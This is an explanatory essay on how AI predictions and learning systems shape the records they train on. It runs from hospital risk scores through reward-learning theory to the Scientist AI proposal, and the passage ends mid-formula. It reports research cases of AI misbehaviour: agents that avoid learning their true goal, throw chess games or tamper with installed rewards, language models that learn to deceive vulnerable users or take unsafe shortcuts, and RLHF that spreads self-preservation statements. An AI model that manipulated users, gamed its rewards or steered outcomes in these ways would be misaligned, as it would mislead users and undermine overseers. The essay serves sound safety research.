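# Learning from records an AI system did not influence, and whether enough of them survive

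## How a system comes to shape the records it learns from

Machine learning means building a computer program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples, called training data, might be hospital files with each patient's outcome, loan files that show who repaid, or text from the web. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters, until the program's outputs match the examples about as well as they can. The resulting program is called a model, and the loss measures how poorly its outputs match the examples.

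A model can change the source of its examples wherever people act on its output. The usual theory assumes it cannot, which is fine for a weather model, since a forecast of rain does not make it rain. But Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges more interest, the loan gets harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. That default goes into the bank's files, where the next model will learn from it.

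An obvious remedy is to train a system only on records it did not influence, so that its actions cannot change what it learns from. Whether this works depends on how a system's influence enters the records and what effect it then has.

### Retraining closes the loop

A model that nobody updates never learns from the records it altered, but models go out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a paper on medical risk scores, says every such score has an implicit expiry date, because patients, treatments and record-keeping habits all change. Drift is the general term for change in the world or in people since the date of the records, whatever its cause. The standard remedy is retraining, which means collecting recent data and fitting the model again.

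The recent data come from the period when the old model was in use. If doctors acted on its scores, the outcomes in the new files partly reflect how the doctors responded. This creates a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data that it or its successors train on. Contamination is any effect of an AI system's outputs on records later used for training.

Measuring how much contamination has changed a record requires comparing it with the baseline outcome, which is what would have happened if nobody had seen or acted on the system's output. The baseline can include medical care, since doctors treated people before risk scores existed. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) therefore interprets a score as the risk under typical practice without the score.

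### A ward of 100 patients

Suppose a ward has 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate if untreated, and without a risk score the staff would treat none of them. A score flags 40 patients, including 24 of the 30. The staff treat everyone flagged, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 24.

| Group | Patients | Would deteriorate (baseline) | Deteriorate in the new records |
|---|---|---|---|
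| Flagged | 40 | 24 (60%) | 12 (30%) |
| Not flagged | 60 | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Whole ward | 100 | 30 (30%) | 18 (18%) |

Twelve people are better off because of the score. But an auditor who checks it against the new records will find that it put the flagged group's risk at 60% when only 30% deteriorated, and may well conclude that it overestimates risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A model predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure, clinicians prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. This apparent error grows as treatment becomes more effective.

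Retraining on the new records then builds in the mistake. The new model learns that patients like the flagged 40 are fairly safe, which is true only while somebody keeps treating them. If this model replaces the old one and the staff become less vigilant, the 24 deteriorate again.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, state exactly how the quantity estimated by the original score differs from the one estimated by its replacement. Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient and Y the bad outcome. The original score ρ₀ estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for patients of that kind. Its replacement estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))], where the "do" term stands for computing the old score and giving it to doctors. A larger sample of the second quantity does not remove the difference. If every patient's doctor sees the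 score, no record shows a patient's outcome without it.

If the hospital keeps retraining, the result depends on how staff respond to the score. If they treat the group only when its predicted risk is above 50%, the score alternates indefinitely. A score of 60% leads to treatment and a recorded rate of 30%, and the retrained score of 30% leads to no treatment and a recorded rate of 60%. If they instead treat a share of the group equal to the predicted risk, a score of p leads to a recorded rate of 0.6 − 0.3p. Successive retrainings then give 60%, 42%, 47% and 46%, where the score settles. This is a self-consistent prediction, or fixed point, meaning that it matches the outcomes recorded after staff act on it. It would pass any check against current records, yet it is 14 points below the baseline.

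Liley and colleagues prove that when intervention increases smoothly with the score, repeated replacement has exactly one fixed point, and that the scores may settle there or swing between two values, depending on how strong the response is. They consider neither result desirable. They give the example of flu vaccination. A population that vaccinates because the risk is high will later see low risk in its records, and could conclude that it no longer needs the vaccine.

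Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. General practitioners have been able to look up version 3 since about 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when doctors could already act on version 3. If a risk factor had prompted doctors to intervene, it might look harmless in the data for version 4, and patients with that factor could lose the attention that was keeping them out of hospital. The paper suggests showing doctors the higher of the two scores, although this makes predictions slightly less accurate.

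Contamination hid a real danger in the ward, but it can also exaggerate one. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model for deciding who gets ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After a few years of this, the hospital retrains the model, and it predicts 0% survival for such patients because those in the new records went without a machine that might have improved their chances.

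### Performative prediction

These are all cases of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about. In their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off economic activity that would make the forecast wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a public forecast can in principle still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. The 46% in the ward is one such forecast.

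Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Write θ for the parameters of a model. Then D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises after someone deploys the model with parameters θ. In ordinary theory there is one distribution D and the model has to fit it. Here each model comes with its own, and the number that matters is the performative risk, the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

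PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Suppose that a model with parameters φ is in use today and someone is thinking of replacing it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk of the replacement in two:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the loss on today's data, and making it small is learning in the familiar sense. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, and making that change small or, better, negative is called steering. A system can therefore get good at prediction either by finding out what the world is like or by making the world easier to predict.

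The ECMO case shows how harmful the steering term can be. A model that predicts a 9% chance of survival where 9% of patients survive has an average squared error of about 0.08, because it cannot predict which patients will survive. Once the hospital has denied all of them ECMO and they have all died, a model that predicts 0% has an error of zero.

Strictly speaking, plain retraining does not reward a model for shaping the records it learns from. Each round picks the parameters with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model left behind. The search treats those data as fixed and ignores how each candidate would change later data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, and they give conditions under which retraining converges to such a model. Roughly, the data must respond weakly enough to changes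 in the parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data seen there never contradict the model, though a better one may exist. A hospital that retrains its model can reach a stable point even if no part of the training aimed for one.

### Influence, incentive and other people's fingerprints

People often confuse three questions about a record: whether the system's outputs affected it, whether the system was rewarded for affecting it, and whether any other AI system or human intervention affected it. The answers differ more often than one might expect.

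Version 3 of SPARRA could influence Scotland's records without having an incentive to do so. Its makers fitted it once, in 2012, and did not change its coefficients afterwards. If doctors used it well, it changed who went to hospital, and therefore changed the records, but later admissions could not affect the fitting. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a collision alarm in a car, which can be in the same position. If the alarm works, drivers brake and the crash it predicted does not occur. Such effects can still occur incidentally when the incentive is removed.

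Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when a behaviour would improve the system's performance. They call it hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. They built a very small test of the difference. A learner predicts two random numbers, each centred on zero, so the right prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random at the next step and becomes trivially easy to predict. The false prediction therefore increases the learner's error at first but reduces it later.

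Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the present error, passed the test by not exploiting the chance to make their own task easier. The experimenters then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, failure rates could be high. The loss was unchanged, but the loop compared learners after their predictions had changed the data, so it favoured those that had made their own task easier. This toy experiment from 2020 proves little about any particular product, but it shows that the incentive cannot be inferred from the loss function alone, because it also depends on the training procedure.

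Training can reward present-day language models quite directly for influence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training strengthens the kinds they prefer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, object that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators. An answer can earn a good rating by being right or flattering, and the rating goes into the training data either way.

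A system can also have an incentive to influence the records it learns from without influencing them. A recommender might gain from driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, and its training might even reward this, but it may be unable to work out which recommendations would drive them away.

An untouched record here is one that the system being trained did not affect, though other systems or people may still have affected it. The Scottish records from 2013 to 2018 were untouched by version 4, which did not exist yet, but version 3 may have contaminated them. Similarly, a new language model may train on web pages that older models wrote. Even a record older than every model can still reflect what humans did. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) points out that historical patient data reflect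 the treatment policy of their time.

### What is in dispute

The value of records a system did not influence depends on whether training on them removes the incentive to shape data and whether enough of them survive to recover the baseline outcome. Meeting one condition does not ensure the other. A model fitted to thirty-year-old hospital files gets no reward for steering today's patients, but it may predict very poorly what will happen to them.

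There are three main views about what to do. The first is to fix the data in advance. Bengio and colleagues propose this for a predictor trained on a fixed dataset, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposes a related approach for systems that learn their goals, in which those goals should depend only on facts that the system's actions cannot change. The second is to keep producing untouched data, for instance with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors do not get the score. A holdout would supply the up-to-date records of ordinary care that *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* says safe updating needs. The third is to accept contaminated records and correct them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) does this by treating the prediction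 as one of the causes of the outcome, so that an analyst can try to estimate its effect.

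## The case for learning goals from facts the system cannot change

Armstrong and colleagues explain their proposal with an envelope. Suppose designers tell a new AI system to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. If the system follows the instruction properly, nothing it does can change its goal, because the note already exists. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the system can write the note itself, and it will score best by writing a reward that is easy to maximise. The designers can remove this problem by telling the system to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched it on. The system can still write a note, but that note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

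The note from an hour ago is an untouched record, and the note that would have been there is a baseline outcome. So the proposal applies an idea about training data to goals, where a mistake may do more harm. A risk score based on contaminated hospital files gives the wrong probability, whereas a system with a contaminated goal can use all its ability to pursue the wrong end.

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a system that takes actions) tries to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function scores each possible course of events. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Designers start with a rough one, the agent finds a way to score highly without doing what they meant, they patch the function, and the agent finds another way. Many researchers therefore have the agent learn the reward function from people's answers, choices or demonstrations. They usually finish that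 learning before the agent starts to optimise. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that learns and optimises at the same time, in a single continuous life, so it can gain reward by changing what people tell it.

### The goal as a fact about the world

In the running example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor wants career advice. The child can ask the mother or the father, and will take the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so banking is the easier goal to score well on.

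A learning process, in their terms, is a rule that looks at a complete history (everything the agent did and observed) and gives a probability to each reward function. The agent's own actions are part of that history, so a careless rule lets the agent choose its goal by choosing what to do. Uninfluenceable learning closes this route by making the goal depend on the world instead:

P(R | h, η, ξ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

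Here R is a reward function and h is the history so far. μ (mu) is one way the world might be, for instance a world in which both parents would say "banker", and the sum runs over all possible worlds. ξ (xi) is the agent's prior, the probability it gives to each world before seeing anything, and P(μ | h, ξ) is the probability of world μ after the agent sees h. η (eta) is a fixed rule for which reward function is right in each world, so P(R | η, μ) is the probability that R is right if the world is μ. The left-hand side is the agent's probability, given h, that R is its goal. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η reproduces all of its probabilities in this way.

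The agent's actions appear only in h, where they help it find out which world it is in, and not in P(R | η, μ). If the child knows that the parents always agree, but not on what, there are two possible worlds, each with probability one half. Hearing "banker" from either parent tells the child what both already thought, so the probability of the banker world rises to 1 and the rule makes banking the goal.

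Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, which means that the agent cannot shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. Ordinary evidence works the same way. A doctor who chooses between blood tests decides what she will find out, and the result may well change her mind, but she cannot choose a test that will raise the probability of disease on average. If a positive result would raise it, a negative result must lower it by enough to balance. Similarly, averaging the left-hand side of the formula over all the histories that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) might produce gives Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | ξ), which does not depend on the policy.

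Learning is riggable when the goal a system can be expected to learn depends on its policy. Suppose a child choosing a career knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is certain to make banking the goal, and asking the father is certain to make it medicine, so the child decides the career by choosing which parent to ask rather than learning it from their advice.

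Riggable learning can also lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother costs a penalty of 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available from the father's answer. But a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would both prefer to avoid the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that any riggable process can be made to produce it by relabelling the reward functions.

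### Why unriggable learning is not enough

An agent that cannot change the probability of each reward function may still be able to corrupt the result. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. "Reward a win for white" comes up half the time either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing white gets its reward when white fails to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and deliberately loses.

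The career example has the same weakness if all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each career then has a probability of one half, whichever parent the child asks. But for the child's learning to be uninfluenceable, a fixed rule would have to assign one right career to each possible world. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. No rule can assign both careers to that world, so there was no fact for the child to discover.

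One theorem in the paper seems to narrow this gap. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of possible worlds, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. But the rule η in that uninfluenceable process may have to set goals that nobody recommended. In the four-way career example, the right goal in the world where both parents say "banker" becomes one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

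The theorem also implies that some uninfluenceable process would make the chess agent throw its games as well, because processes with the same expected reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. Uninfluenceable learning guarantees that a rule about the world determines the agent's goal, but somebody still has to write that rule, and it may not be sensible.

### The parents in a gridworld

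Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on a four-by-three board. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. Taking the money adds 10 under the banker reward function, taking the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor reward function, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right until it has asked someone.

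The "standard" agent takes its goal from whichever parent it asks first. The "counterfactual" agent takes its goal from what would have happened under a default policy of walking three steps east. That walk leads to the mother, so for this agent the right career is the one she would name, and the experimenters scored both agents by that standard. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. The experimenters ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

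| What the parents would say | Standard agent expects | Standard agent truly gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", for certain | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree predictably, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent takes four more moves because it first walks to the mother for an answer that is already certain. Only an answer it has actually received can determine its goal.

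The standard agent does worst when both parents would say "doctor". Asking would commit it to a goal worth 1 at most. If it never asks, its goal stays an even mixture of the two careers, and the money is worth half of 10. So it avoids both parents, takes the money and expects 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by the doctor goal, which either parent would have confirmed, it has made one move and achieved nothing. This is probably the most instructive result in the paper, because the agent has a reason not to find out what its parents would say, even though it tampers with nothing and deceives nobody.

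With all four combinations equally likely, the standard agent asks the father, who is nearer. It expects to score 5.2, the average of 9.7 and 0.7. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then scores −0.3 by her standard, so its average by her standard is 2.45. This figure depends on the designers' choice of the mother as the authority. Had their default policy led to the father, both agents would have asked him and scored 5.2. The lower score measures a departure from the designers' chosen default, and the experiment gives no independent reason to prefer the mother.

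The experiment confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm will find these behaviours without being told to look for them. None of this is evidence about large systems, since the agent has only 36 possible states and a reader can work out every number in the table by hand.

### Two ways to build such a learner

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses how one might build an agent of this kind. The paper distinguishes the reward function the designers intend from the one installed in the machine. In its gridworld example, the designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the installed function rewards rocks by mistake. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past. Two other squares flip the installed values for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent that maximises the reward it observes will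 set both values to +1 and collect everything.

In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and everything the user provides as evidence about it. It does not aim to maximise any installed number, so it gains nothing by changing one. On the same board, if it knows the user's update is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent can have only one reason to influence the user's data, which is to make them more informative. This holds if the data affect the world only through the agent's actions, give no useful information about anything except the goal, and do not directly affect the reward.

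An agent might make its data more informative by forcefully interrogating the user, an example Everitt and colleagues give themselves. The method also relies heavily on a likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of user data under each possible goal. The designers have to supply it, because the agent never observes the intended goal and so cannot learn the likelihood from data. A common choice assumes that the user acts more or less rationally towards the goal. Data that the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption, and a mistaken likelihood may also lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

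The alternative construction is the counterfactual one, in which the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted had it followed some fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process in this way:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

Here π is the safe policy, ρ is the original learning process, and the sum runs over complete histories. For each possible world, the new rule η_π averages the goals the original process would have learned from the histories the safe policy would have produced. This average does not depend on the agent's real actions, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the original was badly riggable. Armstrong's earlier counterfactual oracle, a design for a question-answering system, is a version of the same idea. In the diamond world, a suitable safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent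 that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have switched the reward to diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

The designers no longer have to write down a likelihood, but the agent has to know what would have happened if it had followed the safe policy. It can learn this if the user's corrections come from a stable process that works the same way in the actual and hypothetical cases. Hospitals face a similar task when they try to estimate how patients would have fared without a risk score, but they can leave some patients unscored. An agent that has already acted cannot go back and follow the safe policy instead.

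Another drawback, easy to overlook in the diamond world, is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, a household robot might break a vase, and its owner might then tell it to keep away from fragile things. Under the safe policy, the robot would have stood still, the vase would have survived, and the owner would have said nothing. People often discover what they want by watching something go wrong, and the counterfactual agent disregards what they discover this way.

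### What the designers must settle in advance

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's conduct affects whether and how people intervene. The designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to work out a great deal rigorously beforehand. This is in tension with the reason for learning goals, which was that people are poor at writing them down in advance and need the chance to correct them.

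Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to keep some of that chance. The agent can plan as if its current learning procedure will stay in place, even though people may replace it. It then expects to gain nothing from blocking or provoking a replacement. If the counterfactual method starts to cause trouble, the user can swap it for a procedure that uses the installed reward function directly. The drawback is that the agent also won't protect its learning procedure from accidental damage.

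This proposal is theoretical. Everitt and colleagues work out what would serve an agent that has a given objective, and set aside whether training would produce such an agent. They name practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

The designers also have to define their terms. If the goal is whatever the agent would learn by asking a parent, they must define "asking" and "parent" for a machine that receives only numbers from its sensors. Armstrong and colleagues call this the symbol grounding problem and leave it outside their paper. Language models have made the problem look easier but have not solved it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several models on gridworlds that other researchers had built in 2017 for safety tests, without explaining the symbols. The models often read the boards correctly, recognising lava squares for instance.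 But one of the stronger models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, mistook the square that marks an interruption for an item to collect. It walked into the square, was shut down, and concluded that it must have picked up the item. This earned it a nearly perfect safety score, because the test measures whether an agent resists interruption.

A goal that the agent cannot change may still be the wrong goal, and Everitt and colleagues say that their designs do not solve this problem. Çağatan and Zhao's experiments bear on it, although they do not test goal learning. In one task, the reward rule is fixed and a supervisor is sometimes absent. All four models took a short cut through a hazardous area whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini collected an average reward of 28.09 but scored 13.39 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly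 on the rewards, the gap between reward and the hidden measure grew.

Uninfluenceable learning also assumes that there is a settled fact about what people want. But *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) stresses that people's preferences change and that an AI system can help change them.

### Preference data that the model helped to make

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human or AI judges usually compare pairs of a language model's answers. A separate program called a reward model learns to predict which answer the judges will prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the language model produces the answers being compared, it influences the record that the reward model learns from, so the procedure appears at first sight to be open to rigging.

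Williams and Carroll (2024) provided early evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who would reward this behavior. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so the problem would barely have shown up in an average over all users.

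The paper closest to the concern of Armstrong and colleagues is the more recent *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), which describes a mechanism that does not require manipulating anyone. A comparison records which answer a judge preferred but not why. If a model's better answers also happen to have some irrelevant trait, the judges will prefer those answers for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the trait.

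To test this, the experimenters trained a language model so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" repeatedly while its bad answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one did not, against 0.1% the other way round. With twenty human judges, the figures were 36% and 1%. When GPT-4.1 compared two answers that were otherwise alike, it chose the one without the word 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings nevertheless scored the answer with the word higher in about 77% of such pairs. After further training against that reward model, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Nine other traits, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands, and statements in favour of the model's own preservation, also became more common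 when the experimenters used reward models to select among answers.

This learning is riggable in the formal sense, because a model with different habits would have produced different comparisons and therefore a different reward model. But the language model did not need to aim for that result, and as far as the experiment shows, it had no incentive to use its influence over its training data. Hahm and colleagues created the link between answer quality and the trait themselves, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. The effect disappeared when they made answers with the trait no better than the others, but a weak link was enough to bring it back.

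The envelope example suggests an obvious remedy, which is to use a reward model that the language model had no part in making, but this did not stop the trait from spreading when Hahm and colleagues tried it. They tested four reward models, all trained elsewhere and out of the language model's reach. All four slightly or strongly preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise alike. They still made the trait more common, because the answers with the trait were better and a sound judge of quality kept selecting them.

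Contaminated comparisons also do harm by themselves, though. Hahm and colleagues isolated this effect by training two ordinary models, which had no link between quality and trait, against reward models built from the tampered comparisons. The share of answers with the trait rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. Both increases are much smaller than the rise to 100%. This suggests that fixing the reward data in advance would remove a real part of the problem but leave a larger part. In another test, the trait became more common when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it.

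Later corrections also worked poorly. Fresh comparisons in each round suppressed the trait by the fifth, but the answers also improved more slowly. With one of three reward models designed to resist such exploitation, the trait still reached 100%. The other two held it to 59% and 67% but lost much of the gain in quality. A method for detecting the problem had a false positive rate of 56%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply a formula that helps to explain why an independent reward model is not enough. Let g equal 1 if an answer has the unwanted trait and 0 if it does not. Let r be the reward and β the strength with which training pushes towards it. For a given prompt, ideal training changes the frequency of the trait by

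Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance measures how far the trait and high reward go together among the original model's answers, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over those answers. The formula treats the reward as fixed. All that matters is whether the trait turns up more among the highly rewarded answers, whoever built the reward and whenever they did so.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Sycophancy can become linked to reward because judges may prefer answers that agree with the person asking, and comparisons collected before the model existed would contain that preference too. They therefore change the reward instead of the source of the data, subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the original model's level. To do this for any other trait, designers would first have to know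 which trait to measure.

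## The case for a predictor trained on a fixed dataset

A system that learns goals needs some record of what people want. Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy suggests that such a record can teach the system to flatter, even if the record predates the system. The Scientist AI proposal avoids this problem by giving the system no goal to learn. The system would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, and its training would reward only agreement with a fixed dataset.

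Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, is the main proponent of this design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers it as an alternative to AI agents and traces the dangers of agents to how developers train them. Language models first learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for the effects of their outputs. Either stage can leave a model with goals that nobody specified. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is now developing the design, and he and colleagues published a formal safety argument for it in July 2026.

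### From text to statements

The system's data consist of statements that are either true or false, but most text does not come in that form. "Hello!" is neither, and "Red is the best color" expresses a taste. Contextualization rewrites every source as a true statement. "Hello!" becomes a record that a named person said "Hello!" at a certain time and place. Bengio and colleagues also use an FAQ in which the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the Society did state this, whether or not the claim itself is true.

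A record of this kind is called a communication act. A much smaller class of records, written in a different syntax, consists of facts stated directly: measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven theorems.

Whenever a communication act reports a claim, training also makes the system assign a probability to the claim itself. The truth of the claim is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observed it and the system has to infer it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives a drug an even chance of working and then reads that its manufacturer says it works. If manufacturers say this about 90% of drugs that work and 80% of drugs that don't, the probability rises only to 53%. If an independent trial team would say it about 90% of drugs that work and 10% of drugs that don't, the same statement from that team raises the probability to 90%. A thousand copies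 of the manufacturer's claim should raise the probability hardly any further than one does. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the Scientist AI should learn more about the people who make it. The Scientist AI would treat text written by other AI systems the same way, provided somebody can tell where the text came from.

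Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm. Sorting records into verified facts and communication acts will also take more judgement than the definition suggests. Their example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true conclusions that people drew from many measurements, and somebody has to decide which conclusions qualify as verified facts. A false claim recorded as a fact could do more damage than one recorded as a communication act, because the system takes factual records as given. Bengio and colleagues would treat doubtful cases as communication acts, which lowers this risk but leaves fewer facts to learn from directly.

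### The predictor

What the system should believe after reading its data is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the fixed dataset of n records, y is the statement and x is the context the user supplies. P_0 is the prior, the probabilities the system starts with, and ideally it gives shorter explanations of the world higher probability. P_n is the Bayesian posterior, the prior updated on the records. For the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the posterior probability might be 0.05.

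Nobody can compute P_n exactly for a large dataset, so a neural network called the Predictor, or Q, approximates it. Training reduces a loss J that is zero only when Q agrees with P_n on every query. For hard questions, a program called the Explainer proposes sets of intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch. Q assigns each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets. The statements also give people some reasoning to inspect.

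Bengio and colleagues call the target honest in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the range of models available to it, and never on what will happen once somebody hears them. It can still be wrong if the data are sparse or the prior is bad.

### What the training may not reward

A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup could predict that Brazil will lose, then make the prediction accurate by throwing the game. LawZero uses this example to illustrate what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. The Scientist AI design tries to keep steering out of training, so that only the fit to existing data counts.

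Consequence-invariant training excludes any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This includes signals based on effects that someone only predicts or hopes for. The rule applies to the loss, to how the parameters are updated, and to how developers choose among checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved during training.

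Consequence-invariant training rules out reinforcement learning from deployment outcomes. It also rules out releasing several checkpoints, measuring their errors a month later and keeping the most accurate, a practice that many developers would consider harmless. Even if every checkpoint had learned only from old data, this comparison would favour one whose answers had made the world easier to predict. The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' toy experiment selected learners in this way, and it caused the steering to return. Developers may therefore choose checkpoints only by measures they can compute from D_n.

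A predictor therefore gains nothing in the current training run by manipulating future data. Suppose its answers could persuade hospitals to keep simpler records next year. Those records are not in D_n, so they cannot change any term in the loss, and training does not reward parameters for leading to the persuasion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio contrasted this with earlier ideas for question-answering AI that relied on rewarding future accuracy. Such a system might lie now to obtain more computing power or to make the world simpler to predict. LawZero's design does allow later observations to be added to the dataset for a subsequent run, so a predictor's answers in one run may influence the training data for the next.

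Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the condition:

J(Q) = J(σQ) and ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

Here σ is any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and σQ is the predictor after the same reshuffling. ν is the probability that one training step turns the predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t. If the loss favoured a predictor for making a fair coin land heads, swapping heads and tails would change the loss and break the first equation.

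Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that steps left or right along a line, where the predictor's announced probability of a step to the right influences the step. A predictor that shares the symmetry between left and right cannot steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. It can still steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore protects only against goals that some reshuffling would move, and they do not analyse how many real goals are like that. The requirement also applies to the training process rather than to each predictor produced along the way, because a randomly initialised network will almost certainly lack the symmetry. They argue that rewarding consequences breaks the mathematical condition in a standard class of cases, but leave the exact relation between the two versions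 open.

### Predicting effects without a reward for causing them

The training may still ask about consequences. Let Q̃ be the answer that the system actually releases, as opposed to what the network computes internally. The query

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

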